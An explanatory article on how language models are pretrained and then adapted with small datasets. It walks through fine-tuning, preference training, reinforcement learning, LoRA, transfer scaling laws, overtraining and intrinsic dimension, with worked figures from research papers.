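# Transfer learning and post-training: why small domain datasets can change a strong base model

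## What are a base model, fine-tuning and post-training?

Transfer learning is the practice of training a model on one task and reusing what it learned on another. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on it. A developer first trains a neural network to predict text from a very large general collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. The result is a *base model*. The developer then trains the same network further, on far less data, until it follows instructions or works well in a particular field such as law or medicine. *Fine-tuning* means any such further training. *Post-training* is everything done to turn the finished base model into an assistant or a specialist.

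The later training needs far less data than the trillions of words used to train the base model. A few thousand examples, sometimes a few hundred, can change how a strong model writes. The same small dataset can also change behavior its makers didn't intend to change, including whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

### From perceptrons to GPT-1

Transfer learning is older than language models. In 1976 Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi published, in Croatian, a mathematical and geometrical account of transfer in the perceptron, an early and simple neural network. A 1981 report by Bozinovski tested transfer on images of letters from computer terminals and found that earlier training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt later learning. Transfer became routine in image recognition in the early 2010s. The early layers of a network trained on a million labelled photographs respond to edges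 and textures, which appear in almost any picture, so an engineer with a few thousand X-rays could freeze those layers and train only the last ones.

Transfer learning began to work well for text in 2018. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder's ULMFiT trained a language model on Wikipedia, continued the training on text from the target field, and then fitted a classifier to labelled examples. OpenAI's GPT-1 followed in June. It had 117 million parameters and used the transformer, the network design that nearly all later language models share. OpenAI trained it first on unlabelled text and then on a labelled dataset for each task, with minimal changes to the network. GPT-1 scored 72.8 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests on which the previous record was 68.9. Later models dropped the separate classifier and give their answers as text.

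### Next-token prediction

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At every position, it outputs a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training nudges the network's adjustable numbers, called *weights* or *parameters*, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *cross-entropy loss* measures the model's error. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

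A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is" has a loss of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, and a model that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

For a text of T tokens, the loss is the average:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters whose loss fell to roughly 1.7 by the end of pretraining. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 18% (the geometric mean), from a vocabulary of nearly 129,000 tokens. Guessing uniformly at random would give a loss of about 11.8.

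Predicting the next word well requires grammar, many facts, some arithmetic and a feel for how different kinds of writers write, but this objective doesn't reward truth or helpfulness as such. A base model continues a question the way documents tend to continue it, which may be with an answer or with more exam questions. Developers sometimes publish base models on their own, mainly for research. *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), presents five small models of this kind, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

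### The stages of training

Most companies disclose little about their training data. Even models with downloadable weights usually come without their pretraining text or a complete training recipe, as Liu and colleagues point out. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public record, with the data and intermediate versions from every stage for a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Here are its figures for the versions that reason step by step, next to those for Instella-MoE.

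| Stage | Training material | Olmo 3 | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text and code | 5.9 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected maths, code, science, questions and answers | 100 billion tokens | about 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, mixed with shorter ones | 50 or 100 billion tokens | about 214 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example responses | 2.27 million examples | about 2.9 million examples |
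| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse responses | 200,000 pairs | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a way to score answers | about 105,000 prompts | 29,800 prompts |

The agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because Instella-MoE's developers took their midtraining data and most of their post-training data from the Olmo 3 project.

Midtraining and long-context extension keep the next-token objective but change which text the model trains on. In *continued pretraining*, a developer trains an existing model the same way on text from one domain, such as medical journals. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into their midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. A modern base model has therefore already seen many questions with good answers before post-training begins.

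*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. The loss is still cross-entropy, but it usually counts only the response tokens, so the model learns to write the answers and not the questions. *AlphaToken* (2026), a paper on choosing which response tokens to train on, follows this practice. It uses datasets typical of academic work, first 200,000 conversations to turn a base model into a usable chat model and then 63,600 preference pairs.

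*Preference training* shows the model two responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. Both projects in the table used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference point. The contrast can teach the model something that the better response alone cannot. Ettinger and colleagues took their better responses from a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3 32B, and their worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family. Their development model started with an average score of 70.3. More SFT on the better responses alone lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

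In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers and a reward tells the training algorithm which to favour. For Olmo 3, a program compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, test cases checked computer code, and another language model graded open-ended chat. The model answers each prompt several times, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

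Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, so the Olmo team filtered out such groups. Text generated by the model being trained is called *on-policy data*. SFT responses normally come from people or other models, and most of Olmo 3's came from other models.

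*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the data for every stage in tokens, which makes the stages easier to compare than separate counts of examples, pairs and prompts. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for the next two stages, and 45 billion for post-training, which is less than 1% of the total. For SmolLM3, an open model from the company Hugging Face, post-training's share is about 0.3%. These figures understate the work involved in post-training, because a model can generate many answers to a single prompt in RL, and Olmo 3's reasoning answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Training the first 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days for the base stages and nine for post-training, including repeated runs to find good settings.

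These stages produce a general assistant. A hospital or law firm normally starts with someone else's finished model and adds one more round of training, most often SFT, on a dataset hundreds or thousands of times smaller than those in the table.

### LoRA: training a small correction

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and each new task leaves behind another full-sized copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. Most of a network's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and learns a correction to it:

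W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The *rank* r is a small number that the developer picks, often between 1 and 64. Training changes only A and B. (In practice, a constant also scales the product BA.) B starts as all zeros, so W′ initially equals W and the model behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the developer can add BA to W and run the model at its original speed.

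In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, a square matrix with 12,288 rows and columns has 150,994,944 weights. At rank 4, B and A have 49,152 weights each, or 98,304 together, which is about 0.07% of the full matrix. Hu and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 and cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

BA can alter W only along r independent directions, so LoRA relies on the assumption that adapting a model takes few of them. The assumption held in the original paper's tests. RoBERTa base, a language model with 125 million parameters, averaged 87.2 on GLUE with 0.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 86.4 when all of its weights were trained. But the authors expected harder tasks to need more trainable parameters. The formula remains standard, and *BaLoRA* (2026) builds a new variant on it.

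### Behaviour, skill and knowledge

People who disagree about whether fine-tuning "works" are often talking about different kinds of change. A dataset can change a model's *behaviour*, meaning what it does by default with the abilities it has, such as the format, length and tone of its answers and what it refuses. It can change a *skill*, such as solving equations or writing database queries, which the model has to apply to cases it has never seen. It can also add *factual knowledge*, such as the dose of a particular drug or the holding of a particular court case.

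Behaviour, skills and factual knowledge need very different amounts of data. Hundreds or a few thousand examples are often enough to change behaviour. A skill may take thousands of examples if the model is already half competent, and billions of tokens if it is not. Broad factual knowledge comes overwhelmingly from pretraining. Part of the reason is that examples of one behaviour, such as five hundred polite replies, all train the network towards the same result, so each reinforces the rest. Learning one fact does little to help the network learn an unrelated one.

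Olmo 3 offers a rough example of the split. Ettinger and colleagues included just 290 prompts about the model's own identity in an SFT set of 2.27 million. Mathematical skill took far more data. Midtraining on 100 billion tokens raised the smaller model's maths score from 23.5 to 59.8, but raised its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, only from 62.3 to 66.9.

The 32-billion-parameter model's scores diverged in a similar way during the later stages of training. Between SFT and the final version, its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 37.0 to 68.1. Its safety score rose from 64.8 to 83.6, and its score on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 78.1. On PopQA, which asks for little-known facts, its score rose from 33.1 to 37.0 after preference training, then fell to 30.9 in the final version. These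 results show that a model's behaviour and skill can improve greatly without any gain in recall. They don't prove that post-training can't teach little-known facts, because none of this training was designed to do so.

Test scores don't separate the three cleanly, either. In a smaller experiment, the Olmo team started with a mix of 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 more examples of following precise instructions. The score on IFEval, another instruction-following test, rose from 35.7 to 70.4, while the score on a set of mathematics problems didn't change. The MMLU score also rose, from 52.4 to 64.1. The model is unlikely to have learned that much law, history and biology from practice at following instructions. More probably, it became better at giving answers it already had in the form the exam required, so a higher score on a "knowledge" test can reflect a change in behaviour.

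Real domain datasets mix all three. For example, two thousand hospital discharge letters contain a house style, a way of reasoning from symptoms to treatment, and thousands of facts about drugs and doses. A model fine-tuned on them will probably learn the style first, so it may sound like a specialist well before it has a specialist's knowledge.

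## How much domain data does pretraining replace?

A network that has already learned to predict English needs much less Python code to become good at predicting Python than a network starting from random weights. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured the difference in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained transformers of many sizes on Python, some from random weights and others after pretraining on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size, starting from random weights, would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this amount the *effective data transferred*.

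### Effective data transferred

While Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning set, and N is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the formula to the experiments. For the move from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Dividing both sides by D_F gives the factor by which pretraining multiplies the dataset:

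D_T / D_F = k × N^β / (D_F)^(1 − α)

For a model with 1 billion parameters, N^0.38 is about 2,630, so the numerator is about 50 million. With 300,000 characters of Python, roughly the length of a short novel, the denominator is 300,000^0.82, or about 31,000. The multiplier is therefore about 1,600, which means a model starting from random weights would need about 480 million characters to do as well. With 3 million characters, the denominator rises to about 205,000 and the multiplier drops to about 240.

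Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained models on an equal mix of English and programming languages other than Python. For these models, k is 210,000, α is 0.096 and β is still 0.38. The table gives the multiplier for a 1-billion-parameter model in each case, with D_T in brackets.

| Python for fine-tuning | Pretrained on English | Pretrained on English and other code |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 1,600 (480 million characters) | 6,200 (1.9 billion characters) |
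| 3 million characters | 240 (730 million characters) | 770 (2.3 billion characters) |

These numbers are rough. For a 40-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a multiplier of about 470, whereas Hernandez and colleagues estimated about 1,000 from their measured curves. An error of that size doesn't change the general picture, but the formula is too imprecise to calculate exactly how much data a project needs.

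The multiplier falls as the dataset grows because α is so small. Ten times more Python raises D_T by a factor of only 10^0.18, or about 1.5, so D_T shrinks relative to the dataset. Most of what English contributes is therefore in place early in fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that English and Python overlap only in part. Python files contain English comments and function names, which a model pretrained on English already predicts well, but the model has to learn most of the syntax from Python itself.

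Hernandez and colleagues applied the formula to a model the size of GPT-3 given a single character of Python, and estimated that pretraining would replace 370 million characters of Python. Increasing the Python to 300 characters, a few lines, multiplied that estimate by 2.8. They called the estimate speculative because it extrapolates model size by a factor of 100 and dataset size by a factor of 100,000.

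Model size matters more than dataset size here. When Hernandez and colleagues held a small Python dataset fixed and made the models larger, those starting from random weights soon stopped improving, because they had run out of data. The pretrained models kept improving. Since β is about twice α, making the model ten times larger transfers about as much extra data as making the dataset 100 times larger. This is a large part of why small datasets work well on strong base models. (It leaves open how a few hundred examples can steer a billion weights, which researchers study through *intrinsic dimension*, the smallest number of trainable parameters that reaches a set share of full fine-tuning performance.)

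Web text contains some Python, which could have inflated all of these figures. To check, the team added Python equal to 0.3% of the pretraining text, roughly the amount that would have explained the larger models' head start. If Python already in the text had caused that head start, the addition should have doubled the effective data. Instead, the effective data rose 4.5-fold, so most of the original head start came from English.

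The experiments covered only one target language, with training settings tuned for English. They measured loss averaged over every token, so a multiplier of 1,600 doesn't mean that a model recalls 1,600 times as many facts about a domain.

### Ossification

The formula stops working once domain data is plentiful. Hernandez and colleagues set the limit at a tenth of the Python a model of a given size would need to reach 99% of the performance it could achieve with unlimited Python. Well above that limit, models with about 1 million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python did better when they started from random weights than from pretrained ones. The small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that would have brought a model trained from scratch close to its best performance.

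They called this *ossification* because the pretrained weights seemed to have become too rigid to adapt to new data. They didn't investigate whether other training settings would fix it, and they thought large models might well behave differently.

Ossification is a concern for organisations with enough domain text to train their own model. A hospital fine-tuning a large model on two thousand discharge letters has no reason to worry about it, because its model is too large and its dataset too small.

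### The transfer gap

English to Python is one journey, and others may be longer or shorter. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, at 15 points during its pretraining and fine-tuned each version on small samples from five datasets. Barnett, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted the 750 runs with a formula from earlier work on image classification:

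L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

L is the loss on the new domain, p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The exponents α and β are different from those in the previous formula. With more pretraining, the term A × p^(−α) shrinks towards zero, leaving G, which Barnett called the *transfer gap*. More pretraining on the same general text can't remove this gap, and only domain data reduces its effect. Looking for a better-pretrained model therefore makes more sense when the gap is small, and collecting more examples makes more sense when it is large.

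| Fine-tuning dataset | Transfer gap G | Exponent β | Remaining loss E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 |
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 |

If f were 1,000, near the top of Barnett's range, and pretraining were unlimited, the loss would still be about 1.1 above its floor for the encyclopedia, but only about 0.11 above it for the mathematics papers. Doubling the encyclopedia data would remove about 8% of the encyclopedia's excess loss.

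The encyclopedia consists of biographies from a fictional universe that a language model invented for the experiment. The pretraining text couldn't have covered these people, so the large gap makes sense. Other rows are harder to explain by distance from the pretraining data. Pythia's pretraining data included the Enron emails, yet their gap is no smaller than that of a cat's DNA. Barnett explains the DNA's small gap by arguing that it contains little learnable structure, as its high remaining loss suggests, so any model has little to learn from it. That seems right, but it also means that G alone can't measure how foreign a domain is.

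### Laws for continued pretraining

Since 2025 several groups have fitted similar laws to continued pretraining, where the domain data runs to hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, took up the territory where Hernandez and colleagues had found ossification. They pretrained small models on web text for D₁ tokens, continued on code or mathematics for D₂ tokens, and fitted the final loss across more than 450 runs, some of which enlarged the model instead of changing its domain:

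L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ appears in two factors of the formula, with opposite effects. Longer pretraining gives the model a lower loss at the start of domain training through the first factor, but it shrinks the exponent on D₂ through the second, so each further domain token helps less. Dropping this interaction between D₁ and D₂ raised the formula's prediction error by about a third on code and four-fifths on mathematics. With enough domain text, training from scratch eventually becomes better than reusing a heavily trained model, and Liew and Kato proposed using the formula to find that point.

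Early, low-compute experiments can forecast some of this. In *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025) adapted English and Arabic models to French. They fitted a scaling law to models with 15 and 31 pretraining tokens per parameter, then used it to predict the French loss of models with 279. The average error was 0.7%, compared with 3.4% for a law that ignored the length of pretraining. They then used the fitted curves to estimate the fewest tokens that would bring an 8.1-billion-parameter model to a French loss of 1.8 while raising its English and Arabic loss by no more than 2%. The model would need 8.9 tokens per parameter, or about 72 billion tokens, and 34% of those would have to be *replay*, meaning text from the original pretraining languages.

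Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between shared pretraining and specialisation. The Apple team sorted a web corpus into 16 clusters by subject, trained one model on everything, then made 16 copies and continued training each on its own cluster. As the total budget grew, the best plan devoted a smaller fraction to shared pretraining, although the number of shared tokens still rose. At the largest budgets, a single generalist needed up to 50 times as much data to match the specialists. That comparison somewhat favours the specialists, since together they have 16 times as many weights. The clusters were also large, whereas most organisations have little domain text.

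*Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) defines Equivalent Compute, a measure similar to effective data that expresses a model's head start on a domain as an amount of training computation instead of data. The paper uses it to predict a good learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and batch size (how many tokens each step uses). On models with up to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the computation needed to find good settings by up to 92%.

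All of these laws measure data by token count, but some tokens improve the model more than others. *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scored medical text by the base model's *perplexity*, the exponential of its loss, which is higher for text the model predicts less well. Text with low perplexity mostly repeated what the model could already predict, and text with very high perplexity was often noise. Samples in between lowered the loss most, so a law that included the average and spread of perplexity could be used to choose better training text than one based on token count alone.

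The gains from more domain data can shrink quickly, as a small study in finance shows. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, Ponnock (2025) continued the pretraining of Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of US company filings. Each run took under ten hours on a single processor. Most of the improvement came in about the first 250 million tokens, which Ponnock attributes to the regular, repetitive language of the filings. Loss on Wikipedia text changed by only about 0.01, so the models seem to have kept their general ability. However, Ponnock measured only loss, so we don't know whether either model got better at answering questions about a company's accounts.

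### Putting domain data into pretraining

The experiments so far all leave domain data until the end. In March 2026 a team at a company that works on training data, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, tested mixing it into pretraining from the start. They pretrained models with the design of OLMo-1B, an earlier 1-billion-parameter model from Ai2, on 200 billion tokens. In the standard version, all the tokens were general text. In the alternative, between 0.1% and 5% came from a domain dataset of about 300 million tokens, so at the higher percentages the model saw the dataset many times. The team then fine-tuned both versions on the same domain dataset and kept each at the point where its loss on unseen domain text was lowest.

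The mixed version won in all three domains.

| Domain | Reduction in final domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |
| Symbolic music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |

A figure above 100% means that the small model with early domain data beat a standard model three times its size.

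The team attributes this to overfitting. When a model was fine-tuned on domain text alone, its loss on unseen text began to rise after about five passes through the data. A model pretrained on a mix with 5% domain text went through the same data 33 times, yet it overfitted less in later fine-tuning than a standard model that had not trained on the data before. Mixing in general text during pretraining seems to keep the model from memorising the domain examples.

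The reductions in loss are small, at 2% or less, but achieving them without the domain data would take much longer pretraining or a much bigger model. On multiple-choice tests, the mixed models made useful but modest gains of up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory.

It's also unclear how well the result carries over to the base models people actually use. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saw about 30 times as many pretraining tokens as these models. In a run of that length, even a 0.1% mix would repeat a 300-million-token dataset about 20 times, and a 5% mix would repeat it nearly 1,000 times. Repetition was already a problem for smaller datasets in the experiments. With 3 million tokens of music, early mixing stopped helping as pretraining got longer and could do harm. With 30 million tokens, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked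 better than adding it from the start. Most fine-tuning uses a few thousand examples, which typically come to a few million tokens at most, so these experiments give no reason to add datasets of that size earlier.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, provide independent evidence on repetition. In more than 2,000 runs at Apple, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters, they mixed scarce text, such as German or mathematics, into plentiful general text. The number of repetitions is

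r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is the scarce text's share of the mix, D_total is the length of the run and D_target is the amount of distinct scarce text. The best r reached 15 to 20, compared with a common rule of thumb of about four for a model that trains on a single repeated dataset. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss first. Sedova and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models afterwards, so their work supports the claim that general text makes repetition safer, and leaves open whether early mixing beats fine-tuning at the end.

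They also found that relaxing a quality filter can be better than repeating a tiny, excellent dataset. After 30 billion training tokens, a model trained on only the top 1% of documents had a loss of 2.80, while one trained on the next 9% had a loss of 2.33.

The March team estimates that pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model with domain data becomes cheaper than fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter one only after the model has processed about a trillion tokens in use. For developers who start with someone else's model, a more realistic option is replay, which mixes general text into the domain training stage. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that replay made the domain data as effective as 1.87 times as much data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Developers normally use replay to protect old abilities, so the improvement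 on the new task is an unexpected benefit. In the March experiments, replay also helped the standard models, but not enough to match early mixing.

### Overtraining

More pretraining does not always multiply the value of domain data, because it can make a base model harder to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case of this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on a public dataset of assistant conversations. The version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining was a better base model than the version with 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, however, it scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on general benchmarks, roughly level with a version pretrained on half as much text. They named the effect *catastrophic overtraining*.

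To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. At first the base model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so extra pretraining makes the final model better. Past some point the added fragility outweighs the improvement, and the final model gets worse.

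Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation that makes the mechanism clearer:

rise in general loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature

Curvature, or *sharpness*, is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from where pretraining left them. When sharpness is low, fine-tuning can move the weights some distance while raising the loss only slightly, but the same movement raises it much more when sharpness is high.

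Springer and colleagues didn't find overtraining in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens, so it isn't a general rule for strong models. The smaller model showed it at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-7B was trained on only about 430. If this ratio determines when overtraining begins, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, at about 850, would be well below the threshold, but nobody has established that it does.

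Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the overtraining problem to learning rate decay. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which improves the base model. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, two open models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of the run, sharpness was flat until the rate began to fall, then rose quickly. SmolLM3 also started to forget more in fine-tuning at the same point. A developer who had compared only early and late versions would have attributed these changes to the number of tokens.

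The timing suggests a causal link, although Rofin and colleagues say it doesn't prove one. Both the length of pretraining and the fall in learning rate at its end probably matter. In the small-model experiments by Springer and colleagues, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, but models trained on more tokens were nevertheless more fragile. When Liew and Kato started domain training from versions saved before the learning rate fell, their formula still fitted better with a term for diminishing returns from longer pretraining.

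Watts and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original overtraining paper, tried to make base models less fragile. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimisation, shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the training update there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers the model towards weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. In a 60-million-parameter model, fine-tuning on code then raised general loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5. They also tested the method at a more realistic scale, using it for only the last 50 billion training tokens of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already trained on 4 trillion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, this model lost 31% less of its general benchmark performance than one finished with standard training.

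The small models that held up better in fine-tuning had a similar or slightly worse loss beforehand. The best base model came from lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training, but the model that held up best in fine-tuning came from lowering it over only the last 5%. So the base model with the best published scores isn't necessarily the best one to adapt. The surest way to compare two candidates is to fine-tune both on a sample of the domain data.

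Someone adapting a finished model can't change how its pretraining ended, but can choose the learning rate for fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues trained four models with about 1 billion parameters each until they fitted the same conversations equally well. Those trained at lower rates kept more of their general ability. This may be part of why Ponnock's financial models, trained at a very low rate, forgot so little. But Springer and colleagues found that a low rate sometimes left the model worse at the new task, and Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest rate that avoids this.

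## Why does a huge model not overfit a few hundred examples?

A model overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning the pattern behind them, so it does badly on new ones. According to statistics textbooks, this is a risk whenever a model has more adjustable numbers, or parameters, than examples. A straight line, for example, has two parameters and can pass exactly through any two points, whatever the true relationship is. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model, has about 355 million parameters. Researchers often fine-tune it on MRPC, a set of about 3,700 sentence pairs labelled for whether the two sentences mean the same thing, which gives about 96,000 parameters per example. The fine-tuned model labels about nine in ten new pairs correctly, even though by the textbook rule it should memorise the training labels and learn nothing useful.

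Large networks can memorise their training data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit completely random labels. Fine-tuned models also overfit if training goes on too long, as in the experiments on early domain data. Yet a sensible amount of fine-tuning usually produces a model that works on new examples. The leading explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs, so the change that fine-tuning has to add can be described with very few numbers, and the model's total number of weights is a poor guide to whether it will overfit.

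### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few. They used a method that Chunyuan Li and colleagues had proposed in 2018, which moves all the weights but only along a few random directions:

θ = θ₀ + Mz

θ₀ is the list of D pretrained weights, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and M is a random matrix with D rows and d columns. The measurement goes like this:

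1. Fine-tune all D weights in the ordinary way and record the score.
2. Pick a small d and fill M with random numbers, which never change afterwards.
3. Set z to zero, so that the model starts out identical to the pretrained one.
4. Train only z. Changing one entry of z moves every weight in the model at once, in proportions that M determines.
5. Repeat with other values of d. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from step 1.

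For example, if ordinary fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, the target is 76.5%. Storing M for RoBERTa-Large with d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes, so the team used a structured random matrix that a computer can apply without storing it. In the best-performing version, a few of the d numbers set how strongly each layer changes.

| Model | MRPC (about 3,700 pairs) | QQP (about 363,000 pairs) |
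|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers for MRPC, which fit in less than a kilobyte. QQP, a similar task with pairs of questions, has about 100 times as many examples but needed less than four times as many numbers. Within each family, the larger model needed fewer numbers than the smaller one, or the same number. RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design as BERT but much more pretraining, needed fewer than BERT.

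To test the effect of pretraining, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, even though the model was pretrained only to fill in hidden words and not on any of the six tasks. Harder tasks had a higher intrinsic dimension throughout.

The 90% target is easier to reach than it sounds, however. About two-thirds of the MRPC pairs mean the same thing, so a model that always answers "yes" gets about two-thirds right. A model that reaches 90% of the full score has closed only around 60% of the gap between always answering "yes" and ordinary fine-tuning. But random directions are a crude choice, and a well-chosen set would probably need fewer numbers.

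### Why a short description limits overfitting

Suppose the pretrained model and the random matrix are fixed in advance, and an update to the model takes b bits to write down. Then there are at most 2^b possible updates. If any one of them is tested on m examples, the probability that its accuracy on those examples exceeds its true accuracy by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

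Training searches through the possible updates and picks one that does well, perhaps by luck. The probability that even one of the 2^b updates is that lucky is at most 2^b × e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

t = √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

With probability at least 1 − δ, no update's performance on the training examples exceeds its true performance by more than t. The formula doesn't include the number of weights in the model.

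For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, with δ at 5% and 16 bits for each number, the formula gives a t of about 729 if training can set all 355 million weights freely. That bound is useless because accuracy can't exceed 1. If training can set only 207 numbers, t falls to about 0.56. This is still a weak guarantee, since a model with 90% accuracy on its training examples might have a true accuracy of 34%. The formula covers the worst case, and real models do far better. Aghajanyan and colleagues give a version without constants, in which the gap grows in proportion to √(d/m). They also found that versions of their model with a lower intrinsic dimension had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Intrinsic dimension therefore seems to be the right kind of quantity to count, but counting it doesn't prove that 3,700 examples are enough.

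The argument also has a gap, which they acknowledge. The bound applies only to models trained through the small list z. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight separately, and it isn't guaranteed to find a simple solution even when one exists.

### The kernel view of ordinary fine-tuning

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked at ordinary fine-tuning itself. They asked when the weights move so little that the model's output responds to them in a straight line:

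f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f is the model's output on an example x, and g(x) is the gradient, which lists how much that output changes when each weight moves slightly. The approximation has to hold throughout training, and g(x) has to stay roughly the same from start to finish. If so, a training step on one example, x′, changes the output on another example, x, in proportion to

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

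K is called the *kernel*. It is large when the two examples pull the weights in similar directions.

Gradient descent also shows why the number of weights matters so little. Each step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of some training example's gradient to the weights. For a model with a single output and 300 examples, the whole update is therefore a mixture of at most 300 gradients, even if the model has a billion weights. Those 300 gradients are still enough to memorise 300 labels, so this limit can't fully explain why the model doesn't overfit. The model does well on new examples only if pretraining has left it with similar gradients for examples that should get the same answer, such as two favourable film reviews. What it learns from one review then carries over to the other.

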